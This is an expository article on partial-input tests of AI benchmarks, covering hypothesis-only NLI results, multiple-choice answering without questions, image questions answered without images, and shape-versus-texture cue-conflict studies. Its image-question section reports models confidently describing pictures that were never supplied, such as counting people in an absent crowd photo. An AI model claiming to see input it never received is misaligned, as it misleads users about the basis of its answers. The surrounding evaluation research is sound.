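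Dataset builders still draw the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports that two language models scored only 21 to 29% when they saw the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. But the percentages are F1 scores, which fall when a model overuses one label. If the labels are equally common and the score is averaged over them, a model that always answers "neutral" when the premise is missing gets about 17%, whatever clues the hypotheses contain. Even a fair test on the hypotheses would not detect clues that depend on both sentences, such as how many words they share.

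### Eight language models without nouns

The models in these early studies were all trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Large language models that are only given written instructions have had less chance to learn the patterns of a single dataset, but their training data may include the test itself, taken from the web. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight of these models in November 2026, along with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned like the earlier ones.

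Researchers deleted all words of one class, such as nouns, or shuffled the words within each sentence. Without nouns, the bamboo-seller's caption becomes roughly "A selling talking to two on a loading", and the false hypothesis becomes "A is not taking for any of her". In earlier experiments of this kind, human readers found many of the altered items difficult or impossible to label.

The researchers compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled a strong model. A hypothesis containing an obvious clue to the answer was unlikely to fool the model, so ANLI should contain fewer artifacts. The table gives each system's accuracy on intact items and its retained performance (R), the share of its above-chance accuracy that remained after nouns were deleted. The ANLI figures are averages over the dataset's three rounds.

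| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
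| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but 14 to 29% on ANLI. With shuffling, six of the language models kept 32 to 52% on MNLI and 2 to 26% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. They were trained on the same text, and the larger one has more than four times as many parameters.

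After fine-tuning on MNLI items with every noun deleted, RoBERTa still scored 85.8% on intact test items, only 2 points less than after normal fine-tuning. Word order also seems to matter little in training, since pretraining on shuffled text does little harm to performance on many later tasks.

Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the exception. It kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), and it was the only system to do better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. However, the researchers could test it on only 400 items per task and could not correct its scores for a bias towards one answer. It is also a single model, so this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

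The contrast between the two datasets doesn't by itself show that artifacts explain MNLI's high figures. ANLI depends more on exact details. Deleting numbers, for example, barely lowered the scores of four of the language models on MNLI but removed about a third of their above-chance performance on ANLI. Scores on the intact ANLI text are also closer to chance, which makes R less reliable there.

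Adverbs, which include "not" and "never", offer a better clue because they were the only class of words whose loss did clearly more damage on MNLI than on ANLI. When the researchers deleted them, the same four models kept 73 to 77% on MNLI and 82 to 84% on ANLI.

### Had the models seen the answers before?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in several ways, including asking Qwen3.8 to fill in a missing word. Its answers matched the original word exactly up to 70% of the time on some tasks, but mostly because it copied the word from the other sentence in the pair. When the missing word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35%, and it was about the same for MNLI as for ANLI.

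They also searched the published training text of an earlier OLMo model for 13-word runs from the test items. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises and for more than 70% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. The models had probably read more of the text behind ANLI, the dataset on which they lost more. Within each dataset, the models lost no less on items with a matched premise than on the others. Of 80 comparisons, only 7 showed a reliable difference, and those went in both directions. The search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrased or reformatted version of a benchmark.

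The alternative explanation is that the models used clues in the hypothesis. To test it, the researchers trained a hypothesis-only classifier and used it to split MNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when the nouns were missing, and 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled. Results were similar for Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo, but not for the models that the researchers could access only through an API. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items. The researchers have no explanation for this and can't rule out that the API models had memorised parts of MNLI.

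### The 368 new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created their 368 new items to separate the two explanations. They took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any sentence that shared a 13-word run with the older training text. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for 316 of the items. The models based 168 on MNLI's instructions and examples, and wrote the other 148 under rules that banned the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

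The two styles differed as intended. A negation word appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 41.9% of the cue-free items.

If clues and not memory explain the models' robustness on MNLI, it should survive in the MNLI style and shrink in the cue-free style. It did so for all eight models, including Grok:

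| What remains of the text | R, MNLI-style items | R, cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

The second row shows the results when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, a test they ran on every model except Grok. This deletes negations and function words, the small words that hold a sentence together. The bamboo-seller hypothesis shrinks to "woman is taking money sticks". The models now did worse on the MNLI-style items, which had lost their cue, than on the cue-free items, whose answers depended more on the nouns and verbs.

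This reversal is less conclusive than it looks, because deleting "not" from a contradiction changes its meaning and would mislead a careful reader too. Deleting nouns gives better evidence, since it leaves the negation in place but removes most of what the sentence is about. The two styles still differ in other ways, such as the greater length of the cue-free hypotheses, but a comparison within the MNLI style avoids that problem. Without nouns, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models.

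The models scored 93 to 98% on the intact cue-free items. They can't have recalled the answers, because the items were new, and the familiar hypothesis clues can't explain the scores, because a classifier that relied on those clues got only 42%. The models must have compared the two sentences in some way, so they can apparently draw the inference without the usual shortcut. The result covers only short, fairly easy items for which the volunteer checkers agreed with the intended label. The models may also have used clues that depend on both sentences, most obviously word overlap, the cue behind the HANS test. Feng and colleagues showed that a classifier that sees only hypotheses can't detect such clues.

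Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list other limits. Most of the new items had a single volunteer annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The researchers used only English data and one wording of the instructions per task. Their hypothesis-only classifier was simple, so a stronger one might find clues in items they counted as hard.

They also found that models could do well on BioASQ with text removed, but for a different reason. The dataset asks yes-or-no questions about biomedicine and supplies passages of evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always answering "yes", so the wording held few clues. Yet five language models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, compared with 26 to 51% on MNLI without the premise. (Performance here means how well each model's scores separated right answers from wrong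 ones.) The models most likely knew the biomedical facts. As with the sentient experts, they did well on incomplete items without exploiting any flaw in how people wrote them.

### Multiple choice without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the obvious part to remove is the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an early study of this kind, reports that language models given only the answer options did better than always picking the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases, with no training beyond a few examples in the prompt. Researchers have since debated the two explanations named in the title. Abduction here means working out what the question must have been.

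Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, which could write out their reasoning before answering. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly college-level subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would score 25%.

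Reasoning helped much less when the question was missing. It improved accuracy on the full questions for most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but on the options alone for only 15. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored far higher with the question than without it, so they can't have been using only the options. On SuperGPQA, a few models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, which suggests that their scores on the full questions came largely from guessing from the options. The gap widened when the models reasoned before answering.

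The researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC and sorted the strategies they found, which gave them some idea of how the models chose. Some strategies were shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. But the models also ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, such as one that had spiders eating grass, and they often tried to guess the missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that only trees are renewable and considered what a science teacher might ask about them.

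When a model tried to infer the missing question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. Shallow reasoning on ARC accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. A student who worked out a missing exam question from its options would be showing some knowledge of the subject, and the same seems true of a model.

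This evidence depends on whether the traces describe what the models actually did. In one check, Balepur and colleagues planted oddities, such as a duplicate of the right answer, among the options of 42 questions. The models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. The researchers still treat the traces only as "soft evidence". They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, so a model might have remembered a question instead of inferring it, though none of the guesses matched the original question word for word.

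An experimenter can check a suspected shortcut by changing the item. For example, an ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

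*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. Three language models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option and their guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models got 83% right from the options, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6% of the items. That is probably an underestimate, because a model could pick the odd option out first and then write a question to fit it. The options in TruthfulQA are also often complete statements, which makes the question easy to guess however the model chose its answer.

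### What a trained classifier finds in the options

Prompting a model with the options alone shows what it can do without training on the task. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options make chance 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had generated the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which were apparently easy to tell from the originals.

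Without fine-tuning, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. So the options contain enough information for a score of 41%, but a model has to learn the patterns first. An ordinary model that also sees the question may never use them. Chandak and colleagues also make this point, and treat their figures as a lower bound on how many items someone could solve without the question.

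Their results also include a real case of the mistake that Feng and colleagues described. Other researchers had filtered HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to make GoldenSwag. Models prompted with only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag, but a classifier fine-tuned on the options did better, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering had made the problem harder to detect by prompting and slightly worse as measured by the classifier.

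The reverse experiment keeps the question and withholds the options, so the model has to produce its own answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with 2,576 medical exam questions and twelve models, whose accuracy fell by 31.3 percentage points on average. Not all of that loss comes from shortcuts, because recognising the right diagnosis in a list is easier than coming up with it, for doctors as well as models, and ruling out wrong options is a legitimate way to answer. The options also obscured some of the difference between models, since each provider's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

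## Image questions answered without the image

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as what colour a bus is or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The obvious partial-input test is to withhold the picture, which researchers have done since the first large datasets appeared. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recount that on one early dataset, models given only the questions and answer options were competitive with models that also saw the pictures. Dataset builders responded by rebalancing. In VQA v2, for example, they paired questions with two similar pictures that call for different answers, so that the question alone would no longer determine the answer. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) still found about 1.1 million simple rules in VQA v2 that predict an answer from a few words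 or objects. Around 90% of them combined words with objects in the picture, so testing a model on the questions alone could not have revealed them.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) repeated the test with four leading models of late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It used three medical and biological benchmarks and three general ones, two of which consist of video questions. The models received each question with its usual instructions but without the image, and were not told it was missing. On average, they kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

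In a separate experiment from the same study, the researchers asked models 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, and the models described them confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. These descriptions read just like descriptions of real images, so a model's explanation is poor evidence that it looked at an image.

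The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper by Asadi and colleagues "damning" and concluded, "AGI this stuff ain't." The researchers themselves claim less, writing that models do sometimes use images but that it's often impossible to tell from benchmark scores when they do.

### Correcting for chance

The figure of 70 to 80% is a plain ratio, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, and it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test with the images and 30% without them. The ratio is 75%. Retained performance (R), which counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, is much lower:

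R = 100 × (30 − 25) / (40 − 25) = 33

The distortion is worst on yes-or-no questions, which make up all of VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues stress that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. This is almost bound to happen on a yes-or-no test, because guessing scores 50% and images can add at most another 50 points.

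*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to a model with 3 billion parameters. The plain ratio was 83% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has maths problems with diagrams, so the model seemed to need the images equally little on both. After the correction, R was 27 on BLINK and 66 on MathVerse.

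Asadi and colleagues' published counts make it possible to correct some of their own results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they come out as follows:

| Benchmark | Options | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Ratio (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |

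Another of the models got only 32% of the MicroVQA questions right without images, which gives an R below 30. So after the correction, the text doesn't always contribute more than the images. But models can still get a large part of these scores without any image, since 45 to 50% is far above chance on tests meant to measure visual understanding.

### Wording, knowledge and leaked answers

A model can answer an image question correctly without the image if the wording gives the answer away, if the model knows the subject, or if it saw the test item in training. Knowledge of the subject should also help with new questions, unlike an answer it saw in training.

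The clearest evidence about wording comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Leakage is unlikely to explain these results, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark.

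This result shows that the text is enough for a very high score on ReXVQA, but not how the frontier models or the radiologists reached their scores. The small model was also trained on 100,000 answers produced in the same way as the test's, a considerable advantage over a radiologist seeing the format for the first time.

Brown and colleagues found a way to separate learnable patterns in a benchmark's text from a model's prior knowledge. They first scored a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the benchmark's questions without the images. Then they split the benchmark into parts, trained the model on the text of all but one, and scored it on the one left out, repeating this until they had scored every question. Any improvement over the first score must come from patterns in the benchmark itself.

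On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Its questions come from templates, and some answers are much more common than others. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark, 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned a book had the book as the closer of two objects. On MMMU, the college-level predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training didn't help (34.2% before, 33.6% after). Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by relying mostly on what it already knew.

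Nobody has measured how much leakage contributed to the Mirage scores. Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which may be a sign of leakage. The model may have memorised items from the benchmark, or it may only have learned its writers' habits from the public training questions.

### Pretending to see and guessing

Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks with an added notice that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

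The model had the same information about the answer in both cases, so the notice must have changed how it used that information. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question, while a model that assumes there is an image invents a plausible one. To do so, it may draw on associations between that kind of question and the pictures that usually come with it, much as someone might work out a missing exam question from its answer options. But the researchers didn't examine the model's internal computations, and the notice also asked the model to write out its reasons, which could have affected its answers in other ways.

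Anyone who screens a benchmark by asking a model to guess without the images will therefore miss some of the questions it can answer without them. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) did not tell models that the images were missing.

### When the text and the picture disagree

Medical cases are the clearest example of how much legitimate information the text can hold. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used 945 cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a picture, a question and five possible answers. Some questions only ask for the diagnosis, while others describe the patient at length. In the preprint, GPT-4V Turbo scored 63% with both text and picture, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the picture alone. This gives an R of 65 for the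 text alone and 40 for the picture alone.

Accuracy rose steadily with the length of the text for all four models tested. GPT-4V Turbo did no better with both text and picture than with the picture alone on the shortest questions, or than with the text alone on the longest. The people who had answered the same questions online did no better when the text was longer.

One question asked about a rash seen under ultraviolet light. From the text alone, the model answered erythrasma, an infection that doctors identify with ultraviolet light. The answer draws on medical knowledge rather than a quirk of the wording, but it isn't evidence that the model can read a picture of a rash. Leakage of the cases into the training data doesn't seem to explain the scores. GPT-4V was right on 89% of the 35 cases published after its training data ended and on 79% of those from roughly the preceding five years.

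*MedQA-MM* (2026) supports this reading. A text-only model trained on the answer options alone reached 34% on the Image Challenge, and one that also saw the question reached 56%. On questions from AMBOSS, a medical study platform, the figures were 33% and 88%. Most of the useful information came from the questions rather than from odd wording in the options.

Buckley and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V Turbo relied on the text when it had both text and an image. They took the 348 cases it had answered correctly from the image alone and added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's suggestion in 68% of the cases. With an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 7%.

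Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

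Of five models that could take images, three used them to some extent. These three changed 48 to 54% of their correct answers when the correct answer was reversed, and 22 to 26% when it was not. A fourth, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer was reversed. On the full set of 2,548 questions, LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4 both scored lower than a medical language model that got 55% right without receiving any images. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and the AI systems scored 50 to 73%.

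A model can recognise what is in a picture and still answer a question about it wrongly. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked small open models to fill in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. When Gemma 3 4B saw the picture but kept the wrong word it had chosen from the text alone, it still recognised the right activity 93% of the time when asked about it directly. It correctly rejected the misleading alternative, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time.

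### Newer models and other benchmarks

Some other benchmarks depend much more on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest version of the questions when the researchers removed the image.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. It passed 67 of the tasks at least once but only 4 of them all three times, roughly what guessing on questions with two possible answers would produce. One such question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model guessed correctly that the musician could not, saying the director was too far away.

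Scientific questions are easier than others to answer without the image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 of them. Accuracy averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without, although ten of the models received slightly different versions of the questions in the two runs. Accuracy without images was thus 59% of accuracy with them, and R can't be higher than that because correcting for chance only lowers the ratio. The models pointed out the missing image in only 9.2% of their answers.

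Training appears to reduce how often models answer image questions without the relevant image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) fine-tuned ten models to withhold an answer when the image was blank or was not the one the question was about. The share of ungrounded answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when they had the right image.

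### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer. The researcher runs every model without the images, removes each question that at least one of them gets right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

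Those figures overstate how many questions were faulty, because one lucky guess is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed independently at random on a five-option test, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). On a four-option test, the figure would be about 58%.

The models' scores on the remaining questions are more informative:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, all → cleaned (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all → cleaned (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, all → cleaned (%) |
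|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

None of the three models had answered any of these questions correctly without the images. Their scores of 67 to 73% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro are therefore good evidence that they can use images on that benchmark, though the study's headline result tends to obscure this. On MicroVQA, their scores fell to around the 20% expected from guessing. That may mean they can't read microscope images, but the cleaning procedure also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. It removes questions whose wording points to the right answer but keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one, and it tends to keep questions with a mistake in the answer key.

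Asadi and colleagues note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they were only one or two points apart on the cleaned versions, too little to say which is better.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. For 20.2% of its 1,500 questions, three models were on average no more accurate with the image than without it. To estimate what chance would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned the image-free results to different questions, and the figure was still 17.0%. Of the questions where the image made no difference, all three models got more than half wrong both with and without it, and all three got only 26 right without it.

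Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, using handwritten filters that targeted lopsided answers, such as the sizes of objects that hardly vary in size. The score of a model fine-tuned on similar questions then fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

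## Texture, local shape and global shape in image recognition

Withholding the picture shows how well a model can do without it, but not which parts of a picture the model uses when it has one. A cue-conflict test combines two cues that point to different answers and records which one the model follows. In the best-known example, the two cues are an object's texture, such as fur or skin, and its shape.

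### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 recognised a tabby cat in the original photograph, but for the altered picture it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

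The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They used only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that each network could recognize both cues. They then made five pictures for every combination of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

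Ten people took the main version of this test, out of 97 who took part in the study's nine experiments. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score, now usually called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = 100 × shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

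People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and choose the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, on which they did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs might fail on a line drawing just because it has never seen one. The repainted pictures look more like photographs, so the researchers relied on them for their main conclusion that ImageNet-trained networks, unlike people, classify objects more by local texture than by overall shape.

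### Faults in the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this experiment:

- The texture images also contained colours and local shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures crowded with copies of the object, so the "texture" of a bottle was many bottles side by side. A network that recognised the small bottles by their shape would have counted as choosing texture.
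- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole picture, so the texture had an advantage.
- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Other experiments support the second criticism. When Geirhos and colleagues confined the texture to the object's silhouette in one of their own checks, the networks' texture bias weakened. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) measured shape bias again in 86 models after removing the background texture, and scores rose substantially. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on pictures with misleading textures. The size of the original gap between people and networks therefore depends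 partly on how the researchers made the pictures.

The cues were also not equally easy to identify. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of the pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't identify the texture. In other pictures the shape is the harder cue, as in one where elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable.

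Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue, which networks often give. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose only among the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30% on average, so the ratio left out half of their answers. When they could choose from all of ImageNet's categories, the figures were 4% and 21%. Pooling these averages gives a shape bias of 40% in the first case and 16% in the second, for the same networks and pictures.

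As a replacement, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 pictures that each contain one clear cue. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries, test texture. The convolutional networks now recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This shows that networks with a supposed texture bias can often recognise an object by its shape. The two figures don't measure a preference for either cue, because they come from different objects.

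### Removing one cue at a time

When cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the model could do well without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed or weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people and 12 networks. This time, people chose from a list of category names without icons and could also answer "not clear".

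The researchers weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

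| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 | 97 |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

Correcting these ratios for chance changes them little because guessing among 16 categories is right only 6% of the time. The standard ResNet-50's 28% becomes a retained performance (R) of about 23, and people's 76% becomes about 75.

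Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. If so, the standard ResNet-50 still relies on local features. Each tile in the 3 × 3 grid is about 75 pixels wide and covers a ninth of the picture. Shuffling these tiles left the network with 83% of its accuracy, so it needed the overall layout for only a minority of the pictures. It seems to have relied on features too large for a 37-pixel tile but small enough for a 75-pixel one, such as a head or a wheel. This fits the finding by Farahat and colleagues that giving a network patches wider than 47 pixels brought little benefit.

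Comparing the 80% and 28% figures is not entirely fair, because the two changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of a picture's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of its shape. A stronger blur would remove more texture but also damage the edges. The experiment shows that the standard ResNet-50 can do without much of the fine texture, but it doesn't show that local shape matters more to the model than texture does.

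The cues a network relies on also depend on the images it has to classify. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of image, the networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and the networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Relying on texture is reasonable in aerial images, since a ploughed field has no characteristic outline. It makes sense to call texture a shortcut only in tasks where something else defines the object.

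### Why shuffling hurts if patches are enough

BagNet-33 does well on ImageNet with separate patches 33 pixels wide, but shuffling image tiles slightly larger than those patches reduces an ordinary network's accuracy by almost three quarters.

Part of the answer is that the shuffle destroys most of the patches. BagNet's patches overlap and can start almost anywhere, while the grid cuts the picture at fixed places. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch has 192 possible positions from left to right, and only about 32 of them avoid the cuts of a 6 × 6 grid. The same is true from top to bottom, so the share of patches that stay whole is:

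(32 / 192)² ≈ 3%

A 3 × 3 grid leaves about 44% of the 33-pixel patches whole, and a 6 × 6 grid leaves about 38% of the smaller BagNet's 17-pixel patches whole. But the 6 × 6 grid leaves hardly any 33-pixel patches whole, so the 6 × 6 shuffle doesn't test whether a network can manage with intact patches of that size in the wrong order.

The cut patches also introduce straight joins between unrelated parts of the picture. Such joins are rare in the ordinary photographs used to train networks, and networks may process them as the edges of objects. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these artefacts could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. VGG-16 lost much less accuracy when Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures by a method that leaves no joins, though the network was different and the test was more lenient.

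Modern training raised ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62% without changing its design. The network may have learned to use a wider range of features, or it may just have become used to straight-edged damage. Modern training tends to include artificial damage, such as blanking out squares in the pictures, and Burgert and colleagues note that this resembles their shuffling.

Some of the loss may still come from real reliance on larger features. A ResNet-50 has access to these features during training and may come to depend on them, even if smaller ones would have worked nearly as well.

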